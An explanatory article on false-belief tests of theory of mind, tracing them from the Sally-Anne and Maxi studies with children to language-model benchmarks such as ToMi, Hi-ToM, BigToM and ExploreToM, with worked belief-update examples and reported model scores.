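# Perspective-taking tests for language models and the tracking of beliefs that go out of date

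## False beliefs and the tests that measure them

A perspective-taking test checks whether a person, an animal or a computer program can work out what someone else believes when that belief no longer matches the facts. The best-known test is a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back for her marble.

A tester can ask where the marble is now (in the box), where it was at the beginning (in the basket), and where Sally will look for it (in the basket). The first two questions only require keeping track of the marble. The third has the same answer as the second, but it also requires considering what Sally knows, since she didn't see the marble being moved.

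Psychologists use *theory of mind* to mean the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, intentions and other mental states to others and to reason from them. An *actor* is a character whose beliefs may be tested, such as Sally or Anne. The *world state* is what is true in the story at a given moment, whether or not any actor knows it. An actor has *access* to an event if they saw it, heard it or were told of it; Anne had access to the move, but Sally did not. Sally ends up with a *false belief*, one that conflicts with the world state. It is also an *outdated belief*, because it was true when she formed it and became false through a change she did not witness. A *true-state error* is answering a question about a belief with what is actually the case, such as saying "in the box" when asked where Sally will look.

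### Why the belief has to be false

The phrase "theory of mind" entered psychology with Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wanted to know whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and inferring them helps predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four half-minute films of a man in a cage struggling to reach bananas. After each film she chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a way to solve his problem. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on the film in which the man had to unload cement blocks from a box before he could move it. Premack and Woodruff concluded that Sarah understood the man as wanting the bananas and knowing how to get them.

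The philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators saw a gap in this kind of evidence, which Bloom and German (2000) explain with an example in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose you know there is chocolate in a basket, and you see someone searching for food. You may well expect them to look in the basket, but you can predict that from the chocolate's location alone, without considering what they believe. A predictor who considers people's beliefs and one who considers only the facts will give different answers only when the beliefs are false.

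False beliefs make a better test than ignorance. Premack and Woodruff were already running an experiment on access to information, which could separate knowing from not knowing. One trainer always watched food being hidden among a hundred containers, and another never did. Both then gave the chimpanzee useless advice, and the experiment was meant to show whether it would resent only the trainer who knew where the food was. But an actor who merely doesn't know where something is might look anywhere, whereas a mistaken actor will go to one particular wrong place, and a tester can check whether the subject predicts that place.

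When Dennett suggested a way of testing children, he had in mind the audience at a Punch and Judy show, as Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett (2016) recount in *2.5-Year-Olds Express Suspense When Others Approach Reality With False Expectations*. The children see Judy slip out of a box, then squeal with delight as Punch throws it about, thinking she is still inside. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into a question-and-answer task about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is out, his mother moves it to a drawer. Two years later Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, adapted Wimmer and Perner's puppet play to test whether autistic children lack the ability to understand false beliefs, comparing them with typically developing children and children with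 Down's syndrome. They needed a simpler story than Maxi's, so they created the one about Sally and Anne.

### The ages at which children pass

Wimmer and Perner gave children aged three to nine two stories of this kind. None of the three-year-olds pointed to the right place in both, compared with 57% of children between four and six and 86% of those between six and nine. The study's abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, reports that when the four-to-six-year-olds went wrong, they had forgotten the chocolate's original location in only about a fifth of cases. Forgetting therefore does not explain most of their errors.

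Hundreds of experiments followed, with conflicting results, and *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 of them. Nearly all offered two possible answers, so a child who guessed would be right half the time. Children of 41 months and younger did worse than that, and at 30 months, the youngest age in the data, more than 80% of answers were wrong. Guessing doesn't explain scores that low. The children were following a rule, which was to name the place where the object really was. They did this even though, in the main set of conditions, children correctly answered 98% of the control questions ("Where is it really?", "Where did he put it?").

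Performance reached 50% at about 44 months and was reliably above chance from 48 months. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 2.94 with each year of age, so children were about 75% correct at 56 months. Performance did not depend on whether the experimenter asked where Maxi would look, what he would think or what he would say, or on whether Maxi was a doll or a real person. Presenting the move as a deliberate trick helped by about the same amount at every age, so it did not change how performance improved with age.

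The claim that children pass at four is still less certain than these numbers suggest. Medical Xpress (2021) reported experiments that added a third box to Maxi's story. The chocolate moves from the blue box to the green one, and a red box stays empty. A child who understands what Maxi believes should say blue every time, but young children said blue half the time and red the other half. They would answer this way if they reasoned that Maxi will get it wrong because he didn't see the move, and then picked either wrong box. With only two boxes, this reasoning always gives the correct answer. Any two-place test has the same weakness, whether a child or a language model takes it.

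Some researchers claim that children understand false beliefs much earlier. Moll and colleagues returned to Dennett's idea and filmed the faces of two-and-a-half-year-olds at a puppet show. In their second experiment, the children looked tense in 44% of trials in which a puppet was about to discover that her toy or cookies had been accidentally damaged, but in only 6% of trials in which she had seen the accident. In the first experiment, where another puppet did the damage out of malice, the children looked about equally tense whether or not she knew. Moll and colleagues suspect that the children felt sorry for the victim. This is plausible, but it leaves only the second experiment as evidence that the children understood her false belief.

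Findings from eye movements have been harder to replicate. A well-known 2007 study reported that 25-month-olds look ahead to the place where a mistaken person is about to search. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed twice to reproduce this. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 toddlers with the original materials and with two of the original researchers on the team, and found no sign that the children anticipated the action. These results suggest that the method is a poor way to test whether toddlers can track beliefs, but they don't show that toddlers can't.

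### Outdated beliefs and superseded beliefs

Sally's belief became false when the marble was moved without her knowing. This kind of false belief is easy to confuse with a *superseded belief*, which is one that the actor once held but has since replaced on learning something new. Suppose Sally looks in the basket, finds nothing, then opens the box and sees the marble. She now correctly believes that it is in the box, but one can still ask where she thought it was when she walked back in. The answer, the basket, is her superseded belief.

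Three versions of the story show how the questions come apart.

| What happens | Where is the marble? | Where does Sally think it is now? | Where did she think it was just after putting it away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne moves it while Sally is out | Box | Basket | Basket |
| Anne moves it while Sally watches | Box | Box | Basket |
| Anne moves it while Sally is out; Sally returns and finds it | Box | Box | Basket |

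In the top row, Sally's belief is outdated, and she still holds it. In the other two rows, she has given up the belief that the marble is in the basket, and when she watches the move, that belief was never false while she held it. A reader who tracks only each actor's current belief can answer every question about the top row. Questions about superseded beliefs require a record of past beliefs, since Sally's current belief is "box". The reader may also be more tempted to answer "box" to these questions, because the marble is there and Sally now believes it is.

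The middle row is also a *true-belief control*, a version of the false-belief story in which the actor sees the change, so the right answer is the current state. Testers include these controls to catch shortcuts. A reader who has only learned to name the first hiding place will pass the top row and fail the control.

Psychologists have also tested children on superseded beliefs, usually the children's own. In one test, an experimenter shows a child a crayon box, the child says it contains crayons, and the box turns out to hold candies. The experimenter then asks what the child thought was inside before looking. Young children tend to say "candies", moments after saying "crayons". Their first belief never went out of date, because it was wrong from the start. Wellman and colleagues compared 117 conditions of this kind with 118 matched ones about another person's false belief and found no difference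 between them. *Developmental Readiness in the Understanding of Own and Other's False Beliefs*, a study of 78 children aged 41 to 47 months, found that the children had less trouble with their own earlier false beliefs than with someone else's. The pooled result is based on far more data. Neither result establishes how hard it is to recall the superseded belief of a character in a story, which is the task language models face.

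### From puppets to text

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of writing to predict how a text continues. To give it Sally's test, a researcher writes out the story, adds a question and reads the answer. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), covers such tests from ToM-bAbI (2018) and its successor ToMi (2019) to more than ten recent ones. ToMi's stories come from templates, with irrelevant sentences mixed in at random. Each story comes with a question about reality, one about memory, and others about each character's beliefs.

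The question "Where will Sally look?" is about a *first-order belief*, which is a belief about the world. Some of the questions are about a *second-order belief*, which is a belief about another actor's belief, as in "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" More levels can be added, though Premack and Woodruff guessed that about four are enough to make people uncomfortable.

ToMi also introduced a stricter *joint score*, which Chen and colleagues call story accuracy. A story counts as solved only if every answer about it is correct. Someone who guesses between two places on six questions will get about three right, but will solve the whole story only once in 64 tries. A model that always names the marble's true location will also get some questions right, but its joint score for Sally's story will be zero.

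Language models now solve the classic version of the false-belief test, as Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) note in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. But small changes to the story have sharply reduced their accuracy, and researchers disagree about what a correct answer proves.

Moving the test from puppet shows to text changed what the test-taker has available when answering. A child at a puppet show also sees Anne move the marble, but has to answer from memory. A model has the entire story in front of it when the question arrives, including the sentence that puts the marble in the box. Chen and colleagues describe models in these tests as passive observers, and one could add that these observers see everything. The test depends on this full view, because a friend who had left the room with Sally could say "in the basket" without any theory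 of mind, simply from sharing her ignorance. The model has been told where the marble is, so it has to set that information aside to answer correctly.

According to Bloom and German, the task requires a child to follow what both characters do, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both hiding places, and understand that the question is where she *will* look, not where she should. A text version makes much the same demands on a reader, once the test has a rule that fixes the right answer for each actor. The reader has to do *state tracking*, which means keeping a correct record of the world as events change it, here from basket to box. For each event, the reader must work out who had access to it, often only from a remark that somebody left. The reader must then keep Sally's belief unchanged while updating the record of the world, and answer from her belief rather than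 from that record. If Sally later opens the box, the reader must update her belief and still remember the old one.

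## How a test item fixes what each actor believes

Anyone can mark the answers to Sally's story by eye, but a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions for comparing models, may contain thousands of stories. A program usually writes them. To produce the answer key, the program needs a rule for working out what each character believes by the end of the story.

### The update rule

Take one fact that can change during the story, such as where a key is, and call it x. Write s_t(x) for its true value after event t, and O_t for the set of actors who see that value when event t happens. Then B_t(a, x), actor a's belief about x after event t, is

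- s_t(x) if a is in O_t;
- B_{t−1}(a, x), the belief a already had, if a is not in O_t.

Whoever sees the change now believes the truth, and everyone else goes on believing what they believed before.

Bolander (2016), in *Seeing is Believing*, wrote a rule of this kind in a formal logic of belief. His first version built Sally's ignorance into the description of Anne's move. It gave the right answer about where Sally thinks the object is when she had left the room, but wrongly gave the same answer when she had stayed. He fixed this by recording who is watching whom as part of the situation. Leaving the room then changes who is watching, so the same description of moving an object works no matter who is there to see it.

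A second-order belief, B_t(a, c, x), is what actor a thinks actor c believes about x. It becomes s_t(x) only if a and c witness the event together, and otherwise it stays the same. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, apply the same condition at any depth, so a third-order belief changes only when every actor in the chain is a witness.

It matters whether two actors learn something together, because if they learn it separately, one may not know that the other knows it. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) retells a story that Perner and Wimmer gave to children in 1985. John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park, and Mary goes home. The ice-cream man tells John that he is moving to the church, then meets Mary on the way and tells her too. Both now know where the van will be, but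 John doesn't know that Mary knows, so he expects her to go to the park. Two actors can also see the same event when only one of them knows that the other saw it. In Bolander's example, a boy puts chocolate in a drawer, leaves, and then watches unnoticed as a girl moves it to a box, so she still thinks he believes it is in the drawer.

Here is the rule applied to a longer story. Anna and Ben see a key put in a drawer. Ben leaves. Anna moves the key to a jar and closes the jar, and then Ben comes back. Anna leaves, and Ben finds the key and moves it to a bag.

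| Event | Who sees where the key is | World state | Anna believes | Ben believes | Anna thinks Ben believes | Ben thinks Anna believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Key goes into the drawer | Anna, Ben | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| 2. Ben leaves | Nobody | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| 3. Anna moves the key to the jar | Anna | Jar | Jar | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
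| 4. Ben returns; the jar is closed | Nobody | Jar | Jar | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| 5. Anna leaves | Nobody | Jar | Jar | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| 6. Ben finds the key in the jar | Ben | Jar | Jar | Jar | Drawer | ? |
| 7. Ben moves the key to the bag | Ben | Bag | Jar | Bag | Drawer | ? |

At the end, the key is in the bag, Anna believes it is in the jar, and Anna thinks Ben believes it is in the drawer. A tester who asks "Where does Anna think Ben thinks the key is?" can tell from a wrong answer which mistake the reader made. A reader who answers "bag" has made a true-state error, and one who answers "jar" has given Anna's own belief instead of what she thinks Ben believes.

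The rule also implies that every belief matches the world state at some earlier moment. Anna believes the key is where she last saw it. She believes that Ben thinks it is where the two of them last saw it together, at event 1. To answer a belief question, the reader therefore has to work out which moment the belief matches and remember the world state at that moment.

### Where the rule runs out

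The table has question marks where the rule gives no sensible answer. Ben left Anna in a room with the key in the drawer and later found it in the jar. He would probably conclude that she had moved it and believes it is still in the jar, though he might instead suspect a third person. Taken literally, the rule implies that Ben thinks Anna believes "drawer", since she wasn't there when he found the key. The rule covers what actors witness, not what they infer from evidence, so a careful test writer would leave this question out.

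Even the other columns depend on assumptions left unstated in the story, one of which is that beliefs persist. Ben has been out of the room for a while, and a real person in his place might be unsure where the key is now, but the rule never makes anyone unsure. In Bolander's logic, too, an actor who misses an event believes that nothing happened.

Another assumption is that Ben learns nothing about the key by walking back in. Nematzadeh and colleagues instead make all containers in their stories transparent, so anyone who enters a room sees where everything is. They did this to keep the different kinds of story as similar as possible. Otherwise, some stories would have needed a sentence like "Sally looks inside the pantry", and a model could have learned to give a fixed answer whenever that sentence appeared. Under their convention, Ben would see the key in the jar at event 4 while Anna was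 in the room with him. By the end, Anna would think that Ben believes the key is in the jar, so the correct answer to the second-order question would change from "drawer" to "jar" for the same story, unless the story says that the jar is closed.

The rule must also cover testimony. If Anna had told Ben where the key was before she left, the simplest policy would be to treat Ben as a witness. That works in the ice-cream story, where the man tells the truth and both children believe him, but it fails when somebody lies or a listener has doubts.

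### Three stories and four questions

Nematzadeh and colleagues modelled their benchmark on bAbI, a set of toy reading tasks from Facebook. In one bAbI task, a program reads that Mary went to the bathroom and then to the office, and has to say where she is. The benchmark has three types of story, and in each one Anne moves milk from a fridge to a pantry. Sally is in the kitchen during the move in the true-belief story, but has already left in the false-belief story. In the second-order false-belief story, Sally also leaves before the move, but she comes back after Anne has gone and sees the milk in the pantry, so Anne is wrong about what Sally believes.

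The benchmark has four kinds of question, and the story type fixes the answer to each.

| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: where was the milk at the beginning? | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
| Reality: where is the milk really? | Pantry | Pantry | Pantry |
| First-order: where will Sally look for the milk? | Pantry | Fridge | Pantry |
| Second-order: where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk? | Pantry | Fridge | Fridge |

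As with Sally's marble, the memory and reality questions require no theory of mind, so they serve as controls. If a program gets them wrong, its mistakes on the belief questions may not come from a failure to track beliefs.

In 2018, Nematzadeh and colleagues trained four small neural networks on thousands of these stories. When each story stood alone, the best version of every network answered perfectly. When several stories ran together in one text, with a question at the end, overall accuracy fell to between 82% and 94%, and no network met the researchers' standard of 95% across the whole set of tasks. The networks could answer where the milk was, but all four fell short on the memory questions, which asked where it had been earlier. The network with the best overall score got only 35% of the memory questions right on one type of story.

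One of their side experiments gives a reason not to read too much into such scores. A network that could store 50 sentences answered the first-order question in false-belief stories correctly 5% of the time. When the researchers cut its storage to 10 sentences, its accuracy rose to 97.5%. It could then hold at most two of the stories in the text, so there was much less to interfere with its answers.

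These results, from networks trained only on stories, are out of date. By 2023, the general-purpose language models that Sclar and colleagues tested answered memory questions almost perfectly.

### Shuffling the script: ToMi

Another weakness of the 2018 stories was that they followed their scripts too closely. In the examples that Nematzadeh and colleagues print, the true-belief story has four sentences, the false-belief story five and the second-order story seven. A program could identify the type of story by counting sentences, and the type determines all four answers.

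Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, dealt with this by shuffling the events in their benchmark, ToMi. Sally may leave before or after Anne moves the object, and she may then stay away, come back, or enter a different room. Anne may or may not have left by then. A third character may come and go, and the story may include up to two irrelevant sentences about someone liking or hating an object.

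Since the order of events no longer reveals the type of story, the program records every character's beliefs as it writes and uses that record to label the finished story as true-belief, false-belief or second-order false-belief. It discards surplus stories until it has equal numbers of each type. ToMi's answers therefore come from tracking beliefs through whatever events occur, whereas each story in the earlier benchmark followed a script for a type chosen in advance.

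ToMi's conventions are not entirely clear. Sclar and colleagues describe its containers as opaque and write that the second character learns of a move only by being in the room when it happens. But the program also produces second-order false-belief stories, and Anne can be mistaken about Sally's belief only if Sally learned the new location while Anne was away. In the program, this can happen only if Sally comes back into the room. So returning seems to reveal where the object is, as it did in 2018.

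Some ToMi stories also leave out which room a container is in. In one, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard and a hat is in a basket, but the basket's location isn't given. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver moves the hat to a box. According to the answer key, Ethan believes the hat is in the basket, and in a small study by Sclar and colleagues, 80% of people agreed. When the researchers replaced the hat with an apple and the box with a pantry, only 20% did. Pantries are usually near kitchens, so people assumed Ethan could see Oliver put the apple there. The researchers added sentences stating which room each container is in and corrected the answer key for some second-order questions.

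They also checked whether shuffling had solved the original problem. They further trained a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 ToMi examples, after which it answered 98.5% of ToMi questions correctly. Then they wrote three new sets of stories using the same kinds of event. The model scored 51% on a set that joined two false-belief stories, 68% on a set with a third active character, and 32% on a set in which the object moved several times among four containers. A model that had learned the update rule would have done well on all three sets, so this one had learned what ToMi stories look like instead.

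### More levels, and characters who lie

Even a reader who had never seen a ToMi story could still use a shortcut, because with two containers every answer is either the object's first location or its last. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) made this shortcut much harder to exploit. Its stories have five characters, an average of seven containers and about 26 lines, compared with nine lines in ToMi. Each story comes with five questions, from "Where is the object really?" up to a fourth-order question about where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks the object is. Even if no character appears twice in a question, five characters allow 120 different fourth-order questions about one object. The benchmark has 600 questions, according to *Decompose-ToM* (2025), and each offers 15 possible answers.

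In half of the stories, the characters also make deceptive claims about where things are. In one example of how this affects the update rule, five people are in a workshop with a pear. Emma moves it to a blue suitcase and leaves, followed by Charlotte and Benjamin. Aiden moves it to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella moves it to a red chest and leaves last. Aiden then announces to everyone that the pear is in a blue drawer.

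Under a convention used by He and colleagues, a listener trusts a speaker who left the room after the listener did, since the speaker may have seen more. Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin therefore trust Aiden and believe that the pear is in the blue drawer. Isabella left after Aiden, so she ignores him. Aiden himself still believes that the pear is in the crate. The pear has never been in the drawer, so Emma's belief no longer matches the pear's location at any point in the story, and a reader can't work out her belief by remembering where the pear has been.

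Nobody would guess this convention, so the model gets it in a list of notes with each story. According to the notes, every character tends to lie, which would be a good reason to trust nobody. The notes also state that everyone knows the order in which people left, so Aiden could work out that Isabella won't believe him. But in the paper, speakers also assume that all their listeners trust them, in which case Aiden thinks Isabella believes him. The right answer to "Where does Aiden think Isabella thinks the pear is?" depends on which of these two assumptions the answer key follows.

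GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when He and colleagues ran their tests in June 2023, answered just under 60% of the questions correctly when it explained its reasoning. The researchers also used a version of the joint score that counts an answer only if the model has answered every lower-order question about the same story correctly. On this measure, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the reality question to nearly zero at the fourth order. The model often seemed to stop too early. Its second-order answer matched its first-order answer 72% of the time, although the two correct answers matched in only 31% of cases. In the story of the key, that would mean answering "jar" when asked what Anna thinks Ben believes.

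### Causal templates: BigToM

The benchmarks so far all involve objects in containers, and their stories read as if a program wrote them. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduces BigToM, a benchmark that keeps the control templates provide but has GPT-4 write the sentences. Each template has slots for what a character wants, what she perceives, what she believes as a result, and an event that changes the situation. In one story, a barista named Noor wants to make a drink with oat milk. She fills a pitcher with oat milk, then a colleague replaces it with almond milk.

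The answer depends on one further sentence, in which Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The rest of the story stays the same. In the update rule, this means adding Noor to O_t or removing her. The researchers can also replace the swap with an event that changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play, to check that a model isn't just reacting to any event. They made 5,000 test items from 200 templates, with 25 such variations of each. They estimate that about 3% of the stories contain commonsense errors.

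Gandhi and colleagues tested GPT-4 on stories that GPT-4 wrote, which may seem circular. They reply that writing a plausible sentence for each slot is a different task from working out a belief that the story leaves unstated. They also had Claude 2, another company's model, write a second set of stories. On those, GPT-4 did about as well as on its own stories, and better than Claude 2 did.

Some BigToM stories explicitly state the character's first belief, with a sentence such as "Noor believes that the milk pitcher contains oat milk." When Noor later saw the swap, including this sentence lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 99% to 91%. The model sometimes gave the stated belief as her current one, although it was out of date by then. Many weaker models had more trouble with such sentences than GPT-4 did.

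BigToM also has questions that can't be answered with the update rule. They describe what a character does and ask what she believes, without mentioning whether she saw the change. For example, Mei, a pearl diver, spots a promising oyster. An octopus opens it, finds no pearl and swims away, and Mei dives down to collect the oyster. Presumably she still believes there is a pearl inside, but she could have seen the octopus and gone down anyway. People gave the expected answer to false-belief questions of this kind only 72% of the time. A model's answer to one of these questions isn't necessarily wrong if it differs from the answer key.

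### Which benchmarks are still difficult

Some of these benchmarks are now too easy to distinguish between good models. Networks solved the simpler of the two 2018 sets in the paper that introduced it. In 2023, GPT-4 nearly solved BigToM's questions about what a character believes after seeing or missing an event. It got 97% of the pairs right in stories that didn't state the first belief, counting a pair only if both the true-belief and the false-belief version were correct. ToMi is close to saturated for models trained on it. Chen and colleagues judged in 2025 that other models could nearly solve ToMi if they perfectly identified the events a character knows about. That would mean most of the remaining difficulty is in working out who is in O_t, and very little is in applying the rule afterwards.

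Hi-ToM has stayed in use longer. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) still used it in October 2026, and described accuracy as falling steadily with each added level of belief, with deceptive claims making the higher levels especially hard. In Hi-ToM and the earlier benchmarks, two characters who see the same event always know that they both saw it. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) dropped that assumption and allowed secret witnesses, like the boy watching his chocolate being moved.

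## Keeping track of the events in a story

Suppose a tester asks a model where Anna believes the key is at the end of the story in the last section, and the model answers "drawer". The right answer is the jar, because Anna put the key there herself. The model may have misread a sentence and concluded that Ben moved the key to the jar. It may have read every sentence correctly but lost track of the move after later events. Or it may have tracked every event correctly but misjudged Anna's belief, perhaps by assuming that anyone who leaves a room must have out-of-date beliefs. These are errors of *parsing*, *state tracking* and *belief reasoning*, respectively. All three can produce the same wrong answer, but only the error of belief reasoning is a failure of theory of mind.

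Testers usually try to separate mistakes about events from mistakes about beliefs by adding control questions about the facts. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) did this with ToMi stories and GPT-3. The largest GPT-3 model answered 90–100% of the factual questions correctly, but only 55–60% of the belief questions. The gap still shows up in some newer models. *Jev-ToM* (2026) reports results on FANToM, a benchmark of conversations that people join and leave. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got 97.7% of the control questions right, but only 24.2% of the belief questions.

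But a control question doesn't test much tracking. A reader can say where the key is now by finding the last sentence that moves it, but needs the order of the moves, entrances and exits to say where Anna thinks it is. *PICTURE* (2026) introduces a prompting method and analyzes 50 ToMi questions that GPT-3.5-Turbo got wrong with it. In 80% of them, the model's reasoning misstated the character's perspective, for instance because the model confused the order of events. In the other 20%, it skipped a necessary step, such as someone's exit. A model can therefore pass the control questions and still get a belief wrong because it lost track of who was where.

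Language models make some errors because they lack knowledge of how the world works. Tomer Ullman altered false-belief stories so that the character was no longer mistaken, but GPT-3.5 often answered as if the character still were. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work on his stories, which traced many of the errors to failures to make inferences such as that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. Stating these facts in the story fixed many of the errors.

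### ExploreToM's language of actions

Sclar and colleagues built ExploreToM, the 2024 generator with secret witnesses, to find stories that a particular model gets wrong. It represents a situation as the world state plus every character's first-order and second-order beliefs. Each action is a small program that updates all three. When Beth leaves the kitchen, for example, the program changes her location and applies the update rule from the last section to everyone's beliefs about it. People in other rooms therefore still believe she is in the kitchen.

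Each action also has preconditions, so Beth can't leave the kitchen unless she is in it. Characters can enter rooms, move objects between containers or rooms, change an object's state, pass on news and discuss a topic, privately or with the whole room. A character can miss an event in the same room because they are looking at their phone.

Someone has to program the effects of each action by hand, which limits the number of actions. But many events affect beliefs in the same way. Peeling an apple and covering it in chocolate both change the apple's appearance, so one action represents both, and a language model supplies the details.

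ExploreToM's questions are also more demanding than ToMi's. ToMi's memory question asks where an object was at the beginning of the story, while ExploreToM's questions can ask where it was before any event.

### Searching for stories that a model fails

ExploreToM builds a story three actions at a time and tests the model on the story so far. It decides which partial story to extend using A*, a standard search method. Each partial story s gets a score,

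f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

and the search favours low scores. Here g(s) is the share of questions about s that the model answers correctly, so the search prefers stories that the model finds hard. The other term steers it towards stories that meet the tester's requirements, such as having three people and two rooms. The program writes 50 random continuations of s, finds the share r that meet the requirements, and sets h(s) = 0.1 × (1 − r). Since h(s) can never exceed 0.1, the model's accuracy usually matters much more. For each finished story, the program can test up to 50 partial ones.

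Sclar and colleagues ran the search against three models, with 18 sets of permitted actions. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general-purpose model of 2024, did worst when objects moved between containers and between rooms, answering 9% of first-order questions correctly. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B scored 0% when objects moved between containers and some witnesses were secret or distracted. Human annotation matched the answer key on 99 of 100 questions, so errors in the key don't explain the low scores.

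Each of these two scores is the lowest of that model's 18, on stories chosen because the model had failed them. GPT-4o scored 77% when the characters only had private conversations. It scored 61% on a random sample of questions from all the stories found by searching against it, including second-order questions that the search hadn't targeted. When the researchers used the same computing budget to generate stories for Llama without the A* search and kept the hardest ones, those stories were only two percentage points easier.

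The scores are also old, because Sclar and colleagues queried GPT-4o in early December 2024, though they presented the work at a conference in 2025. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same model on 1,066 ExploreToM questions, and it scored 67%. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) adapted the generator for newer models. They built stories that lead to particular beliefs and asked about each belief and the related facts. Their joint score counts whole stories rather than individual questions.

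| Source | Model | Stories | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | GPT-4o | Hardest of 18 sets, searched against GPT-4o | Single first-order questions | 9% |
| Sclar and colleagues | GPT-4o | Sample of all sets, searched against GPT-4o | Single belief questions | 61% |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o | ExploreToM's dataset | Single questions | 67% |
| Slater and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku | False-belief stories, no search | Whole stories | 10% |
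| Slater and colleagues | GPT-5 | False-belief stories, no search | Whole stories | 77% |
| Slater and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | False-belief stories, no search | Whole stories | 81% |
| Slater and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | False-belief stories, no search | Whole stories | 84% |

The newer models did far better than Claude 3 Haiku on identical stories. It is not known how they would do on stories found by searching for ones that are hard for them, and Slater and colleagues suggest testing this next.

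### Questions that should only need tracking

ExploreToM can also test state tracking. Sclar and colleagues call a question "interesting" if the answer depends on which character it is about. If the answer is the same for every character, a reader only needs to know what happened. All three models scored lower on these uninteresting questions, though one would expect them to be easier. GPT-4o answered 37% of them correctly, compared with 58% of the interesting ones. Llama scored 31% and 49%, and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, scored 26% and 45%. The researchers conclude that language models lack robust state-tracking skills.

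This may be true, but poor tracking alone doesn't explain the result. Interesting questions require tracking too, so a model that can't follow events should do badly on both kinds. Something else must make the uninteresting questions harder.

The wording of the questions could contribute to these errors. The researchers' example of an uninteresting question is "Where does X think Anne is right now?", which is a true-belief control because everyone in the story knows where Anne is. A model that has learned to associate such stories with false beliefs might name a place where Anne used to be. It would then have misjudged X's belief without losing track of Anne. Asking "Where is Anne?" about the same stories would help distinguish this error from a failure to track her location.

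### What training on ExploreToM changed

Sclar and colleagues also used their generator to produce training data. They fine-tuned (further trained) the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 examples, each with a story, a question and an answer. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM and from 75% to 81% on BigToM. On FANToM it stayed below 1%, which the researchers attributed to its conversations being much longer than the training stories.

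They then trained models on five versions of the data, in which the share of stories with at least one interesting question ranged from 0% to 100%. A model needed as many of these stories as possible to do well on ToMi. If poor tracking were the whole problem, practice on stories that only require tracking should have helped about as much.

Stories in which beliefs differ are rare unless someone looks for them. The researchers generated random stories using ToMi's three kinds of action, and only 13% to 32% of them had an interesting question, depending on the number of people and moves. Only 5% to 9% of all questions had an answer that differed from the world state. They suggest that ordinary training text probably has a similar bias, since news articles, for example, seldom require the reader to keep track of conflicting beliefs.

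Later experiments cast doubt on whether this kind of training teaches a general skill. Lu and colleagues trained Alibaba's small Qwen models on a mixture of Hi-ToM and ExploreToM questions, rewarding correct answers. Even the smallest, with half a billion parameters, improved from 61% to 93% on ExploreToM. But as the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 79%, its written reasoning became 88% shorter. The researchers suspect that the smaller models learned rules that fit the structure of these datasets. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on ExploreToM alone. It improved on ExploreToM, but its accuracy on a FANToM task fell from 27% to 14.5%.

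### PDDL-MIND: letting a program keep the record

Another way to find out how much tracking matters is to do it for the model and see which errors remain. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* with a system called PDDL-MIND. It uses the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal language for describing what actions require and what they change. They first wrote one fixed set of rules for actions such as moving, opening, grabbing and telling.

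In one of their examples, Karen is in a kitchen. She walks to the fridge, opens and closes it, then opens and closes the microwave, which has a bag of chips inside. The system handles the story in four steps:

1. A language model translates the opening description into formal facts, such as "(at Karen kitchen)".
2. The language model translates the events into a list of actions, such as "(open Karen fridge kitchen)".
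3. An ordinary program runs the actions in order. Before Karen can open the fridge, the program checks that she and the fridge are both in the kitchen. If so, it records that the fridge is open and that Karen has seen everything in it. If an action's preconditions don't hold, the program skips it. Here the language model had also listed a move from the kitchen to the fridge, as if the fridge were a room, and the program left it out.
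4. The language model answers the question using the resulting trace, which lists the objects the character has seen and the remarks they have heard after each action.

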